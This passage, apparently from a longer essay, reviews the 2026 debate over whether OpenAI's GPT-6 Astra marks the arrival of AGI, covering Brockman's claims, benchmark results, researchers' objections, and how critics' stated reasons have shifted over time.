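Brockman was more cautious at first, saying at about the same time that he was "70 to 80%" of the way to believing that AGI had arrived. He expected AGI within a couple of years, and thought it would still be uneven but able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

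Five months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The AGI Society reports that Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." He also suggested that people might later see this period, and perhaps this model, as the point when AGI was created. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he emphasised Astra's ability to operate a computer, including working through spreadsheets and filling in forms. Huang then wrote that "AGI has arrived".

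Astra's ability to use a computer fell short of the standard Brockman had set in the spring. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 but only 41.4% on AutomationBench, according to OpenAI. The following month, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them. A system with that record might count as AGI under a definition based on breadth, but hardly under OpenAI's charter.

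Both men also had commercial reasons to announce AGI, since OpenAI was selling Astra and Nvidia is one of OpenAI's main partners. But Altman had the same reason as Brockman and had recently called AGI "irrelevant" as a marketing term.

Bauschard, who writes about education, pointed out that Brockman had announced an era rather than a test result. Nobody needed to agree on what a smartphone was for the smartphone era to begin. Reading the claim this way makes it more reasonable but also much harder to prove wrong, because an era can begin with a system that is not AGI, and people can only name the era with confidence later.

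### How researchers replied

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra could not. This is close to the standard Chollet set in 2024. Anyone can check it, but Walsh was making a prediction and gave no example.

Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to OpenAI's definitions of AGI. She asked why economic value should set the threshold for intelligence, when it depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI has also described AGI as "generally smarter than humans", and she asked which humans it meant and what AGI would be smarter at.

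Johnson did not believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition or measurement was stable enough to support that judgement. This is a good objection to Brockman's announcement, but without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra is not AGI either. Her reasoning is therefore a better argument for leaving the question open than for answering no.

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, thought the main thing missing was the ability to invent. Astra could work out how an unfamiliar game worked and then win it, but nobody had shown that it could come up with new concepts or research programmes. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing this ability by training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it can develop general relativity.

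In November, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This is only partial evidence that AI can invent, because Riemann had already stated the problem, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself that physics needed a new theory of gravity.

According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers were warning in October that Astra's record scores depended on heavily optimised prompts. This criticism doesn't fit the ARC-AGI-3 games very well, since Astra's near-perfect score there came mostly from letting it keep its earlier reasoning. By then, public argument was also shifting from whether OpenAI had built AGI to whether it could release its models safely. The same article reported that OpenAI had abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns.

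### New reasons for old verdicts

The evidence people cite has changed more than their conclusions have. Until 2023 they mostly cited single outputs, such as GPT-2's unicorn story or the unicorn that GPT-4 drew in code. After that they increasingly argued about scores on the bar exam, olympiad problems and Chollet's puzzles. By 2026 they were also citing finished work and research. Brockman described an engineer who gave a model a design document and watched it build the program, test its speed and improve it. He also described a physicist who got a solution in 12 hours to a problem he had been working on for some time. Chen and colleagues cited new mathematical proofs when they argued that AI already has general intelligence.

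People still used the older kinds of evidence. Cowen relied on conversation in 2025, and Brockman celebrated Astra's benchmark score. But a proof or a working program is better evidence than an impressive paragraph, because other people can check it regardless of how intelligent it seems.

Several people have kept the same verdict throughout while giving new reasons for it:

| Person | Verdict | Earlier reason | Later reason |
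|---|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | Language models are general | LaMDA could explain a joke and apply a concept the user had just defined (2021) | Mastering language opens up an unlimited range of tasks (2026) |
| Gary Marcus | They are not AGI | GPT-3 thought a little grape juice would kill someone (2020) | Astra will probably have trouble with open-ended tasks (2026) |
| Ethan Mollick | "Jagged AGI" | o3 was better than people in many areas but unreliable (2025) | Fable 5.2 built an entire literature course but didn't notice that it was dull (2026) |

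This is reasonable if the new reason follows from a standard the person already held. Since at least 2023, Agüera y Arcas has judged a model's generality by its range of uses. Marcus has included reliability in his criteria for AGI since well before the models improved.

But Marcus's examples of model failures go out of date every year or two as developers fix them. In his October 2025 lecture, he mentioned models that could not label the parts of an elephant and that drew five hands when asked for three. A critic in this position needs to explain what result would change his mind, and Marcus has done so in the list of ten tasks he wrote with Miles Brundage.

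It is harder to say what would change Agüera y Arcas's mind. He already counts the first large language models as general, and later models can do more, so no failure by a new model is likely to persuade him that AGI hasn't arrived. According to Musser, the field used to keep redrawing the line between machines and people, but the leading companies are now trying to erase it.
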